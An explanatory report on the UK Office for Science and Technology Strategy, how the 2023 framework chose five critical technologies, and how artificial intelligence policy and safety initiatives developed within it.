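# The UK Office for Science and Technology Strategy and the choice of critical technologies, including artificial intelligence

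## What the office was and how it worked within government

The Office for Science and Technology Strategy (OSTS) was a small unit in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Boris Johnson's government set it up in 2021 to advise ministers on which technologies the country should concentrate on. Its work led to the Science and Technology Framework, a plan running to 2030 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in March 2023. The framework listed five "critical technologies": artificial intelligence, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. AI also had its own unit, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, and from September 2021 its own national strategy, so OSTS had to work with AI plans that other officials had written.

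### Origins and leadership

The office grew out of the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy. Ministers promised new structures at the centre of government to pursue "strategic advantage", their term for a lead in science or technology that makes a country richer, safer or more influential than its rivals. Andrew McCosh, an official with a background in history and security, then ran an internal review of how to do this. His review produced OSTS and the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a committee of ministers for OSTS to serve. This account comes from Louise Dunsby, the office's deputy director, who gave evidence on 15 March 2022 to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022). The inquiry's hearings are the fullest public record of how OSTS worked.

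McCosh told the same hearing he had found that questions about science and technology went to various Cabinet committees, some domestic and some for national security, and that no single committee had considered them consistently. He said people outside government had asked him for long-term aims they could plan investment around, often citing the net zero climate target as a model.

In early June 2021, before the office had been named, Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called it the "S&T Strategy Unit" in *Critical and emerging technologies* (2021), a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The government publicly announced the Office for Science and Technology Strategy and the National Science and Technology Council on 21 June, as the Academy of Medical Sciences recorded in *Prime Minister's plans to make the UK a global science superpower* (2021).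 Vallance would head the office in a second post, as National Technology Adviser, and the prime minister would chair the council. Press reports date the council to June or July 2021. Baroness Neville-Rolfe said in *National Science and Technology Council* (2022), a written answer on behalf of the Cabinet Office, that it became a Cabinet committee in October 2021.

As chief scientific adviser, Vallance brought evidence to whatever policy ministers were considering, whereas his role as National Technology Adviser was to shape policy about science itself. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 22 March 2022 that he was holding both posts while the office was getting started, and that ministers would have to decide whether they were one job or two. McCosh ran OSTS under him as director-general and was also deputy national security adviser for science and technology.

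The office had about 20 people in March 2022, and McCosh aimed for around 45 by the end of the following year. Dunsby, an electrical engineer, acknowledged that 20 people would not come up with all the answers, and she wanted roughly a third of the larger team to be secondees from outside the civil service. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already lent one, and the government had moved its Office for Talent into the unit.

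### From assessment to decision

The work was meant to start in the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the chief scientific adviser. Its director, Stuart Wainwright, told peers that over the years GO-Science had tended to stay out of setting science and technology strategy, and that this task would fall to OSTS. GO-Science was to assess technologies independently and compare the UK with other countries. Vallance complained to the peers that people in Britain very often call the country world class at something without defining the term or offering any comparison. GO-Science built a new Technology and Science Insights team for the assessments, which put scientists beside economists, data analysts and intelligence analysts. In a letter of June 2021, Vallance described £3 million of extra money, about 30 staff, and the use of data on publications, patents, early-stage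 investment and industrial activity. The planned assessment staff was larger than OSTS itself at the time of the hearings.

OSTS turned these assessments into choices for ministers. Dunsby described the task as identifying the outcomes the UK wanted from science and technology, then the critical technologies needed to reach them, then how government could use its powers to help. She imagined officials presenting technology options to the council, reminding ministers that the UK has far less to spend than the United States, and asking what they wanted to do with the money. Vallance explained in *UK's quest to be a global science superpower* (2022) that OSTS also acted as the council's secretariat and tracked what happened to the council's decisions.

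The NSTC, a Cabinet committee, made the decision. Neville-Rolfe noted that a Cabinet committee's decisions have the same authority as those of the full Cabinet and bind every minister. By February 2022 the government had chosen four broad areas of focus: a sustainable environment, health and life sciences, security and defence, and a digital, data-driven economy. Baroness Brown of Cambridge, who chaired the inquiry, pointed out to both McCosh and Vallance that almost any rich country could have adopted these policy goals. McCosh replied that the UK's advantage would come from how well it pursued them. The environment secretary did not have a seat on the council, although a sustainable environment was one of the four areas. Vallance said the council could call in any minister whose subject came up.

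Departments and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, were then responsible for carrying out decisions. Wainwright argued that research money alone would not be enough. To excel at quantum technology, for example, a country may also need new regulation, security rules, foreign investment and infrastructure, which are the responsibility of different departments. OSTS was supposed to coordinate this work, monitor progress and report back to the council. Vallance wanted OSTS and the NSTC to take on only matters that no single department owned and that were big enough to need joint action, and to send the rest back.

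Baroness Brown asked whether the model for the British office was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president. McCosh called the two analogous but not the same. He said the main difference was that the American office had no single Cabinet-level committee focused on science and technology advantage to which it could propose strategy. The United States does have a National Science and Technology Council, so his contrast must be about what the British committee was for and what it could decide.

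### The limit on steering research

The office could pick technologies but not research projects, because under the Haldane principle researchers, not ministers, choose which projects receive public money. McCosh said that the principle still applied "very strongly", and that core research was the responsibility of UKRI, the research councils and academics. He expected the council to influence applied research through what he called a high-level steer, which UKRI and the business department would turn into programmes. The steer might become more direct as a technology came closer to use.

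Dame Ottoline Leyser, UKRI's chief executive, described a similar division of responsibilities to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 26 April 2022. She said government could legitimately set high-level objectives, including priorities among technologies, and that it was UKRI's job to decide how to deliver them. She compared the system to a diamond, with OSTS and the NSTC at the top, the departments across the middle and UKRI at the bottom, delivering for all of them.

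The boundary between basic and applied research is hard to draw. Asked whether OSTS and UKRI shared a definition, Wainwright said that OSTS would follow UKRI's. UKRI, the funder, therefore decides where the boundary lies. Defenders of Haldane would probably want that, but it also means that the principle protects only what UKRI classes as open. Leyser said that fully open competitions, in which researchers propose whatever they like, made up about 12% of UKRI's budget. She added that much of the rest also supports basic science, through doctoral training, institutes and block grants to universities.

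Lord Krebs argued that most of the important discoveries in fields such as climate and health had come from academic curiosity, not strategic initiatives, and asked how a strategy built on priorities would accommodate that. McCosh replied that OSTS would leave discovery science alone and regarded it as the base for everything else. Nothing in the hearings contradicts him, but ministers had other ways to influence research. Richard Jones, a physicist and innovation scholar at the University of Manchester, told peers in February 2023 that the law behind UKRI had given government more direct control over the research councils, and that extra approvals from the business department and the Treasury had followed.

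### Another layer of bureaucracy?

Early in the March hearing, Baroness Brown challenged McCosh on whether another set of organisations would inevitably bring more bureaucracy and slower decisions. He accepted that a central unit carries some overhead, but said the intention was to make the whole process "slicker, more efficient and more decisive". Krebs, whose research had depended on a research council, asked how this would improve an academic's life. McCosh pointed to a separate review of research bureaucracy and said OSTS could help get its findings considered in Cabinet. Krebs replied that it was odd to create more bureaucracy to work out how to cut it.

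Vallance gave the better defence a week later. He conceded that the risk was real and said it was why he disliked creating committees. But he argued that the tangle already existed, because science was spread across many departments and nobody was responsible for coordinating it. His main example was government purchasing. Countries that are good at growing high-technology companies often use public contracts to give them an early customer, but Britain had no mechanism for linking such purchasing to a science strategy.

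Vallance was less convincing when Baroness Walmsley asked for a chart of all the organisations involved. He offered to show where OSTS fitted but did not want to set out every department's structure. Lord Sarfraz found it remarkable that an office responsible for aligning departments had no such chart. Vallance said officials were still trying to map the system, and he could see the work becoming "a lifetime job".

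The officials' case also depended on the council meeting, since a committee can save time on decisions that need several departments' agreement only if it sits. By 22 March 2022, nine months after the announcement, the NSTC had met once. Vallance said it needed to meet very frequently. By August it had met three times, and OSTS had yet to publish anything substantive, according to Research Professional News' *Otherwise "science superpower" will remain "just an empty slogan", warns Lords report*.

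In their report that month, the peers welcomed both bodies in principle but concluded that without clearer remits the two would become "just another layer of bureaucracy" (UK Parliament, *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks "science superpower" becoming an empty slogan*, 2022). They also complained that it was often unclear who was accountable for delivery, and urged the next prime minister to chair the council regularly.

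### Autumn 2022 and the move to DSIT

The next prime minister, Liz Truss, dropped the NSTC. It was missing from the list of Cabinet committees that the government published on 23 September 2022, less than three weeks after she took office. The number of committees fell from 20 to six, as the Guernsey Press reported in *Prime Minister scraps science policy body in cabinet shake-up* (2022). McCosh had told peers in March that the pursuit of strategic advantage would not work if it was vulnerable to changes of government, and the NSTC was cut after only a change of leader within the same party.

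On 12 October the UK Government set up a "new" council, to be chaired by the chancellor instead of the prime minister (*New National Science and Technology Council established*). Times Higher Education's *Kwarteng-led UK science council downgraded to advisory body* (2022) reports that Nusrat Ghani, the science minister, confirmed that the council was now an inter-ministerial group, which made it weaker. Ministers could discuss science there, but according to Neville-Rolfe's answer, anything needing collective agreement had to go to a Cabinet committee or through ministerial letters. OSTS had therefore lost what McCosh said distinguished it from the White House office.

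Rishi Sunak, who succeeded Truss in late October, soon reversed this. Research Professional News noted in *Prime minister brings back top-level NSTC* that a list released on 3 November again had the prime minister in the chair. The interruption lasted about six weeks, counting from the September list, and for nearly three of them there was no council at all.

McCosh had told peers to expect a clear set of ten-year priorities from OSTS by the end of 2022. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee was still waiting for them on 7 February 2023, when it held the hearing published as *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy follow-up* (2023). Sarah Main, director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, said that OSTS and the chief scientific adviser had consulted widely and identified ten major challenges, but that she believed the document was still unpublished.

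The government announced DSIT that morning, while the witnesses were giving evidence. The new department combined parts of the business department, the culture and digital department and the Cabinet Office, according to the National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2023). OSTS moved into it, according to the UK Government's *Office for Science and Technology Strategy* page. The witnesses liked having a science minister in the Cabinet but doubted that a department could do the coordinating alone. Graeme Reid of University College London said that unless other departments felt they owned the science agenda, ministers would have "just fiddled around with government".

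The move changed where the office sat in government more than what it worked on. OSTS had begun in the Cabinet Office, outside the departments whose work it was trying to join up, and now it belonged to one of them. The power to bind the other departments stayed with the NSTC, which was still on the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2023) in December 2023. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023), Vallance, who stepped down as chief scientific adviser in April 2023, called the council's creation probably the most important structural change, because it made science and technology the prime minister's responsibility. He thought DSIT could look after the broad areas that fitted no other department.

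His two jobs went to different people. Dave Smith, a former technology director at Rolls-Royce, became National Technology Adviser later in 2023. He advises the technology secretary and reports to DSIT's senior civil servant, according to UKAuthority's *Dave Smith appointed as national technology adviser*.

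## How the five technologies were chosen

In May 2021, shortly before the government announced OSTS, Greg Clark wrote to Vallance as chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee. His committee had recommended that the government identify the technologies likely to be critical to the country's prosperity and security over the next ten to twenty years. The government published a list of five almost two years later and described its method in only a few lines. Any fuller account of how officials chose the five has to draw on hearings, a short note on one part of the evidence, and comparisons with earlier lists.

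### The criteria

McCosh first outlined the selection process to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2022. It would start from the long-term outcomes the government wanted. Officials would then consider how a technology's potential or risk could affect those outcomes, and how strong the UK was in it compared with other countries. McCosh called the criteria "quite complicated". His strategy team was still working through them with the rest of government, so he would not name any technologies. He expected ministers to choose a small number of "technology families", groups of related technologies that the government would treat as one item.

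A year later DSIT reported, in *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023), that the government had assessed over fifty technologies against eight criteria. It named the criteria but did not define them, so the explanations here are a reading of the names:

- **Sustainable environment:** would the technology help the UK cut emissions and cope with environmental change?
- **Health and life sciences:** would it improve health or strengthen the industries built on biology and medicine?
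- **Digital economy:** would it help businesses and public services make use of data and computing?
- **National security and defence:** do the armed forces or security agencies need it?
- **International comparison:** how good is the UK at it, next to other countries?
- **Foundational:** do other technologies depend on it?
- **Market potential:** how much could companies earn from it?
- **Threats and resilience:** what could hostile states do with it, and what would happen if supplies failed?

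The criteria cover everything McCosh outlined to the peers. The first four are outcomes, international comparison covers the UK's relative position, and the last two cover potential and risk. Only "foundational" has no obvious counterpart in his outline.

The first four also match the four areas of focus that Vallance had announced in February 2022. *Building a science and technology superpower*, by the business lobby group CBI, lists the areas OSTS would support first in almost the same words as the framework's criteria. DSIT did not explain where its criteria came from, so the link is an interpretation, but the overlap seems unlikely to be a coincidence. If the interpretation is right, half of the criteria were goals that Baroness Brown had said would suit almost any rich country, and finding technologies that suited Britain in particular would have depended mostly on the other half.

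### The five definitions

DSIT defined each of the five technologies in a sentence. Artificial intelligence means machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially machines that learn from data how to do those tasks. Engineering biology is "the application of rigorous engineering principles to the design of biological systems". Future telecommunications are "evolutions of the infrastructure for digitised data and communications". Semiconductors are a class of electronic materials central to everyday devices. Quantum technologies are devices and systems that use quantum mechanics to do things "classical" machines cannot.

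The five technologies are very broad, which matters when officials compare technologies. GO-Science later made this point in *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025), when it explained why it had sorted over 350 technologies into eight families with several levels of detail. Asking whether AI, neural networks or machine learning is the most important is unlikely to produce useful insight, because neural networks are one kind of machine learning, which is itself part of AI. A broad technology can also get credit for everything it includes. Officials may have kept the fifty-odd technologies at a similar level of detail, but nobody outside government can check this without seeing the list.

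Viktória Döme of the University of Cambridge distinguishes critical technologies from emerging ones in *Policy handbook on National Emerging Technology Policy Strategising (NETS)* (2026), which she prepared in collaboration with DSIT. A technology is emerging if its science, supply chains or markets are still unsettled, and critical if it matters strategically, however mature it is. Her example is semiconductors, most of which need little new science or demand. A country that wants a stronger position in them mainly has to build industrial capability and rearrange supply chains.

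### Who made the assessment

There is no known official statement that OSTS ran the assessment, so its part in the scoring is an inference. In the framework, DSIT wrote only that "we" had done it. The case for OSTS is circumstantial but fairly strong. Professional Engineering reported in June 2021 that the new office would review which technologies the UK should prioritise, and nine months later McCosh's team was writing the criteria. On the final decision, UKRI describes the five in *Tomorrow's technologies* as "prioritised by the National Science and Technology Council". Most likely, GO-Science supplied evidence, OSTS turned it into options and ministers chose, as the officials had said the system would work.

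GO-Science's part is better documented. The Government Office for Science's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024), a short note written in 2023 and published in August 2024, describes a Delphi exercise. In this method, experts give their judgements anonymously, see the group's results and can then revise them. The exercise aimed to map technologies to four long-term goals, which have the same names as the four areas of focus.

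It is difficult to say directly how much a given technology matters to something as large as a sustainable environment. The project team therefore added a step in between, which it called technical capabilities: practical things the country would have to be able to do, such as delivering effective health services in people's homes. The exercise then ran as follows:

1. The team recruited 60 experts from government, business and academia, about 15 for each goal, and asked them to propose capabilities.
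2. It merged similar proposals into lists of between 10 and 20 for each goal, which the experts reviewed.
3. The experts scored each capability from 1 (not directly relevant to the goal) to 5 (essential). The team calculated the average score and how widely the scores varied.
4. A workshop for each goal discussed and rescored the ten capabilities on which opinions had differed most.

The project produced a list of 68 capabilities. GO-Science called it a "significant input" into the government's first attempt to compare its strategic interests in 50 technologies, and said the framework had described the analysis as underpinning the choice of the five. The framework's section on the choice does not mention the experts or the 68 capabilities, so GO-Science was presumably referring to the sentence about assessing over fifty technologies.

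This note is the most substantial release on the method so far. The experts judged how much capabilities mattered to goals. Ranking technologies also required deciding which technologies each capability needed and how much it needed them, but the note gives no results for that step. It also does not cover the other four criteria.

GO-Science may also have contributed to the long list. In *Finding the technologies that matter* (2022), its Technology and Science Insights team said it had been tracking 65 emerging technologies for two years. To qualify, a technology had to be well defined and not yet commercialised. It also had to interest several departments, contribute to growth, productivity or influence abroad, or speed up other technologies. The framework's fifty-odd technologies cannot simply be a shortened version of the 65, because semiconductors, as DSIT defined them, have been on the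 market for decades and so would not have qualified.

### The missing scores

DSIT did not publish the names of the technologies it rejected, the scores of any technology, the weight of each criterion or the cut-off that produced a list of five. It is also unclear whether the scores determined the choice. DSIT wrote that the approach had "informed" the choice of a "portfolio", so ministers may have balanced the list or overruled the ranking.

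Later statements have added little. Viscount Camrose, then a DSIT minister, said in a written answer of March 2024 that the five were chosen because they draw on UK strengths, create opportunities for growth and support national security (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). No known parliamentary answer or freedom of information release contains the scores or weights.

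The government had been much more open two years earlier, when the business department (BEIS) published *Methodology to Identify Emerging Technologies with UK Commercialisation Potential* (2021), a technical annex to that year's Innovation Strategy. Officials started with a list of 300 technologies that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan had drawn up in 2018, and merged them into 37 broader ones. BEIS ranked the 37 by the UK's strength in research and development, giving equal weight to public funding, research outputs, private funding and patents. It then tested the top 25 for business capability, with a weight of 40% for companies, 30% for the volume of equity investment (money raised by selling shares) and 30% for the number of equity deals. This produced a top ten, led by AI.

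The strategy is better known for its seven "technology families", and accounts of their origin differ. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies*, a review of a decade of such lists, the government grouped the 25 technologies into the seven families. BEIS wrote that the innovation agency Innovate UK had identified the families in a separate exercise, and that BEIS's own 25 technologies fitted inside them. BEIS's account is more reliable because BEIS drew up the list of 25.

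Weights can decide a ranking. Suppose technology A has many companies but little investment, while B has fewer companies and more investment. Which one ranks higher can depend on whether the number of companies or the amount of investment is given more weight.

| | Companies | Equity volume | Equity deals | Total at 40:30:30 | Total at 70:15:15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 63 | 76.5 |
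| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 69 | 64.5 |

At BEIS's weights, A totals 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 63, and B wins with 69. If companies count for 70% and the other two measures for 15% each, A wins by 12 points. A wins whenever companies carry more than half the total weight and the other two measures share the rest equally. A reader who has the scores but not the weights therefore cannot check whether A or B should have won.

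BEIS analysts tested how their rankings changed under different weights. When they gave more weight to private funding and patents, agricultural technology fell from 11th to 27th in the research ranking. When they favoured public funding and research outputs, blockchain fell from 13th to 26th. AI came first for business capability under every set of weights. BEIS judged the rankings stable because few technologies crossed the cut-off. The annex contains the tables, so readers can challenge that judgement.

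DSIT called its approach "robust and repeatable", but outsiders cannot repeat it, though officials may be able to. There could be good reasons to withhold some of the scores, since rivals could use a frank assessment of threats and resilience to see where the UK is weak, but those reasons would not justify withholding the weights. Publishing such details was not unusual. In the UK government's *Prioritisation of future innovations*, consultants explained how they had scored 151 groups of innovations on 12 measures to produce a top 44.

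BEIS's figures also give a rough idea of how much the reasoning changed between 2021 and 2023. The table shows the BEIS entries closest to each of the five critical technologies.

| Critical technology (2023) | Closest BEIS entry (2021) | Research rank, out of 37 | Business rank, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | AI and machine learning | 8 | 1 |
| Engineering biology | Synthetic biology | 5 | 16 |
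| Quantum technologies | Quantum computing | 10 | 24 |
| Semiconductors | Microelectronics | 24 | 21 |
| Future telecommunications | None | – | – |

Compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements, had a separate entry and came 30th for research, too low to go on to the business test. AI is therefore the only one of the five that made BEIS's top ten. The two exercises had different aims, and BEIS warned that its business measures favoured digital technologies because digital companies tend to raise money by selling shares. But a method based on existing companies and investment would not have picked quantum technologies or semiconductors. The government must have chosen them largely for other reasons, most likely security, supply chains or expected future markets.

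### Own, collaborate or access

The 2021 Integrated Review introduced another approach, own-collaborate-access, in which the government asks whether the UK should hold the capability in each technology itself, develop it with allies or secure it from others. Officials did not necessarily use this approach to sort the fifty technologies.

Dunsby told the peers that there would be no machine where "we pop a technology in one end" and an answer comes out of the other. She found the three options of owning, collaborating and buying helpful for thinking about the country's position, but did not plan to build a tool from them. "Owning" a whole technology is hard to define, and might mean controlling one part of a supply chain that other countries rely on. The options also overlap, since a country that owns a technology will still have to collaborate on it and buy some of what it needs.

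A single label for "semiconductors" would hide the different approaches the UK could take to different parts of the field. The Royal Academy of Engineering lists chip design and compound semiconductors among the UK's strengths. The UK could try to own a position in design, work with allies on new materials and still depend on foreign factories for most of its chips.

The own-collaborate-access framework is consistent with Dunsby's warning. DSIT chose the five technologies first and planned to use the framework "as a guide" when writing a plan for each. Döme similarly treats it as an aid to deciding where a technology's capabilities and resources should come from.

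### Picking winners

At the same hearing Baroness Walmsley asked whether the strategy meant picking winners. Döme recounts that sceptics of that approach point to Concorde, the civil nuclear programmes and the decline of the British car industry as cases where the state wasted money on bad bets. The Treasury came to prefer "horizontal" policies, such as tax relief for research, which help companies in general without favouring a technology.

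McCosh replied that the government would decide which families of technology to align its efforts around, and leave academics and businesses to find the solutions. It would not choose between lines of early research, or back one technical route over another within a field. Dunsby was more willing to accept the phrase, which she took to mean putting the options to ministers, "not saying, 'Here's a list of three things'". The government published its list of five technologies a year later.

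The officials' distinction is valid, because a government that backs quantum technologies in general does not have to know which design of quantum computer will work. But the sceptics also doubt that officials can judge whole fields, and McCosh's answer does not address that objection. Technology families outside the list lose some attention and perhaps money, so the government is still betting that the five matter more.

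The best British test of backing a few chosen technologies is the Eight Great Technologies, which David Willetts launched in 2012 when he was science minister. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced £600 million for them. The eight were big data and energy-efficient computing, satellites, robotics, synthetic biology, regenerative medicine, agricultural science, advanced materials, and energy storage. Willetts drew on foresight work by GO-Science and advice from research funders. The Royal Academy of Engineering identifies three criteria for the selection: a significant scientific advance, a distinctive British capability, and clear commercial opportunities.

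Willetts set up the list as a test of whether government could identify important general-purpose technologies and help bring them to market. He invited his audience to return in ten years and judge the results. In *Identifying the technologies that will be key to the UK's future*, he concluded that it was "not a bad list". He admitted that the list had left out quantum technology, that self-driving cars and new batteries had taken longer than he expected, and that in medicine he had focused too much on cell therapy and too little on gene therapy. Green Biologics, a company he had used as an example of synthetic biology, closed in 2019 without reaching full industrial production.

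That record supports McCosh's view that families of technologies are safer choices than firms, though it comes from the man who made the list. It is better evidence that the technologies were well chosen than that the policy worked. Big data would have grown enormously even if no British minister had named it. To show that the policy worked, one would need to know how the eight technologies would have fared in the UK without it.

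Richard Jones, a physicist at Manchester, argues in *The shifting sands of UK Government technology prioritisation*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that the UK has to specialise because it has less than 3% of the world's research and development resources. He also counts four significantly different sets of British priorities in a decade, which suggests that ministers have found it hard to keep to their choices.

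Willetts thinks the reasons for choosing technologies have changed since his time. His list was mainly about commercial opportunity, but he credits defence and security experts with later overcoming Whitehall's doubts about industrial strategy. He recalls a Cambridge entrepreneur who was puzzled that the security services were sure enough of his technology's importance to keep Chinese investors away, while the Treasury and BEIS doubted that anyone could judge whether it deserved public money. The framework's criteria are consistent with this account, since they include national security and resilience as well as market potential.

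### What dropped out

AI or data appears in every list the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed. Robotics and advanced materials were among both the Eight Great Technologies and the seven families of 2021, but the 2023 framework left them out. It also dropped energy technology, which had featured in some form since 2013, although "green industries" were among the five growth sectors that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had named in January 2023. Space and agricultural science had already been dropped before then.

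Energy is the most puzzling omission, because a sustainable environment was one of the eight criteria. Ministers may have felt that net zero policy already covered it. The scoring may also have worked against it, because a technology such as AI can earn points under all four policy goals, while energy storage scores mainly under one. If officials simply added up the points, a technology essential to one goal could rank below one that was moderately useful to all four. The Academy gave a similar warning, urging care with weights so that the procedure introduced no bias, and a balance between narrowly and broadly useful technologies so that green ones got proper consideration.

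The warning came out of a roundtable that the Academy held with the Foundation for Science and Technology in July 2024, which produced four principles for choosing better:

- **Purpose:** set clear objectives and tell everyone involved what they are, because different objectives need different strategies.
- **Security:** pursue national security as well as economic advantage, and give suitable weight to technologies the UK needs even if they will earn less.
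- **Analysis:** examine technologies in fine detail, with industry and other departments, and compare the UK with other countries.
- **Ecosystem:** provide the funding, skills and infrastructure that any chosen technology will need.

The framework does well on the last of these, since nine of its ten strands deal with such support. Its criteria also included security and international comparison. Purpose is harder to judge, because the criteria mix commercial and security aims and DSIT did not state which had put each technology on the list. Choosing semiconductors to make money would call for different policies from choosing them to protect supplies. The roundtable's participants did not propose an alternative list of five, but they thought robotics deserved renewed priority, partly because the government was already backing AI. They also suggested considering green technology, neurotechnology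 and defence-related technologies, such as those for positioning, navigation and timing.

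## How artificial intelligence was handled

AI was probably the safest choice on the list. AI or data had featured in every earlier list, and the national AI strategy was already eighteen months old when the Framework came out. OSTS had little left to decide about whether AI mattered, but it could add coordination.

### The Office for AI and its strategy

The Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI) came out of the AI Sector Deal, an agreement worth nearly £1 billion that the government made with AI companies and researchers in April 2018. The business department (BEIS) and the digital and culture department (DCMS) ran the office jointly. It was responsible for AI policy across government and acted as secretariat to the AI Council, a group of outside experts. In January 2021 the council called for a national strategy, and the office published one that September, the UK Government's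 *National AI Strategy* (2021). This ten-year plan had three aims:

- **Investment:** plan for the long-term needs of the people and companies that build AI, including skills, data, computing power and finance.
- **Adoption:** help every sector and region of the economy to use AI and benefit from it.
- **Governance:** get national and international rules right, so that they encourage innovation and protect the public.

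The government argued that AI needed its own policies, beyond those for digital technology in general. Systems that act with some autonomy raise questions about who is liable for what they do. Building them can take expensive computers and large datasets, and products can be slow to reach the market because much of the work starts as basic research. DSIT later reused the strategy's definition of AI almost word for word in the Framework.

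### What the two offices were to do together

The strategy came out three months after the government announced OSTS. In a passage on using AI for the public benefit, the Office for AI undertook to work closely with OSTS and government departments over the next six to twelve months to identify the government's strategic goals and where AI could make a "catalytic contribution" to them. They would use the own-collaborate-access framework and the government's planned innovation missions, programmes to tackle large public problems.

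The commitment was modest, because the Office for AI did not promise to publish the results, change any spending or let OSTS decide anything. The deadline is also uncertain, because the strategy's summary lists what looks like the same task among actions for the "next 12 months and beyond". The closing pages add that OSTS, the NSTC and the National Technology Adviser would help identify the AI capabilities the country needed, but the Government made the Office for AI responsible for delivering the strategy and monitoring its progress.

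McCosh described a different arrangement to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2022. Lord Rees had asked for examples of the new bodies already improving work between departments, and McCosh chose AI. He said that BEIS and DCMS had written the AI strategy with support from their joint office, and that OSTS could now help turn it into a delivery plan that the government would monitor and evaluate. The plan would specify which departments had to fund research, buy AI, regulate it or form partnerships abroad. Ministers on the NSTC would agree to it collectively, and OSTS would track progress and report to them. When Baroness Walmsley noted that he had not mentioned the education department, he replied that he had named BEIS and DCMS only because they wrote the strategy, and that many more departments would have to deliver it.

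The division of work made sense because a unit belonging to two departments has little power over the Treasury or the Ministry of Defence, whereas a Cabinet committee can bind both. But McCosh was giving OSTS a monitoring job that the strategy had given to the Office for AI. He also did not really answer Rees, because he described what OSTS could do for the AI strategy rather than what it had done.

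### The AI Action Plan

Four months later the government published its first update on the strategy, the *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022). The plan contains some of what McCosh had described. It covers more than a dozen departments and agencies, including the tax authority, which was writing its own AI strategy, and the Rural Payments Agency, which used AI to map crops from satellite data. It also includes all four kinds of action he had listed: research, purchasing, regulation and international partnerships.

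The AI Action Plan of July 2022 is hard to monitor because most entries describe things departments had already done or announced, and few of the future actions have a date or a budget. The government said it was still developing measures of progress. The BEIS and DCMS ministers signed the foreword, as they had for the National AI Strategy. The plan does not mention the NSTC, and it mentions OSTS only once, in a sentence about finding where AI could help meet the government's objectives. The Office for AI had taken on that task in September 2021, and ten months later the plan still described it as future work.

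OSTS may have done more in private. McCosh had told the peers that OSTS was working very closely with both departments, and a small coordinating office might not take public credit. But the published plan looks like a collection of contributions from departments rather than a programme that ministers had agreed and OSTS was enforcing.

The UK Government promised to update its *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022) every year, but the plan's web page lists no version after the first. The next was due in July 2023. By then DSIT existed and the Framework offered another way to report on AI.

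### What the Framework promised

In the Framework of March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made two main promises on AI. It would publish a white paper, a formal statement of government policy, on a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. It would also ensure that public services could use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "while managing the risks". That phrase appears in the strands on critical technologies and the public sector, but DSIT did not name the risks in either.

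The Office for AI had planned to publish the white paper in early 2022, and the Action Plan postponed it to the end of that year. It came out in March 2023, the same month as the Framework. The choice of AI as a critical technology cannot have been the reason for writing the white paper, because it was already planned.

### Where risk came in

The Framework treated risk mainly as something other countries might do to the UK. One of its eight criteria was "threats and resilience", and DSIT promised a plan for each critical technology to protect the UK's advantage from "state threats". On this view, AI is a valuable asset that a rival might steal or exploit. Officials may also have considered accidents or loss of control under the threats criterion, which was undefined. A high score for threats could have been a reason to put a technology on the list, since a country needs to understand a technology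 more if it could cause the country harm.

Danger from AI systems themselves is hardly mentioned beyond the line about language models. This is surprising, because the government said in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human abilities whose aims conflict with people's. The Office for AI was to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government, and officials were to work with defence experts and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. The Action Plan does not report progress on either task, and the Framework mentions neither.

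DSIT had a reasonable excuse, since the Framework covered the whole of science and technology policy in 19 pages and the white paper was the natural place to discuss AI's risks. But in the same list of initial work, DSIT promised an approach to engineering biology that would "maximise opportunities and mitigate the risks". It could have included a similar line about AI in general.

By February 2024 safety was prominent. In its progress report, the UK Government's *Science & Technology Framework* (2024), the government placed three new safety initiatives under AI in the chapter on critical technologies:

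- **The AI Safety Summit:** an international meeting that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments signed a declaration on the safety of the most advanced AI.
- **The AI Safety Institute:** a government body, launched the same month, to research the safety of those systems.
- **The Central AI Risk Function:** a team that brings departments together to identify and assess AI risks, with links to the National Risk Register.

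The same pages record that the government had made a case for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. The report's introduction also broadens the idea of strategic advantage to include a reputation for "safe, trustworthy, and responsible innovation". Treating safety as a potential national strength explains how a safety institute could sit in a chapter called "Developing and Deploying Critical Technologies", although its findings might sometimes be a reason not to deploy a system.

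### What the list caused

The Framework did not necessarily produce the items listed under each heading of the 2024 report. The government introduced its account of the summit by citing the progress of commercial AI since late 2022, and ministers would have had to respond to that progress even without a list of critical technologies. Other items in the report can be traced to before the Framework.

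| Item in the 2024 report | Earlier origin | Likely role of the list |
|---|---|---|
| White paper on regulation | Promise in the 2021 AI strategy | None |
| Investment in computing | Review of computing needs, promised in the 2021 AI strategy | Small |
| £117 million for doctoral training in AI | Treasury announcement in the 2022 Action Plan | None |
| Summit and Safety Institute | Response to rapid AI progress | Small |
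| Technology Missions Fund | In place by March 2023 | Possible |
| Guidance on generative AI for civil servants | Promise on language models in the Framework | Plausible |

A progress report can easily make old plans look new. The 2022 Action Plan includes £117 million for 16 doctoral training centres, and the 2024 report includes £117 million for 12. The matching sums suggest that this was the same money, despite the different number of centres.

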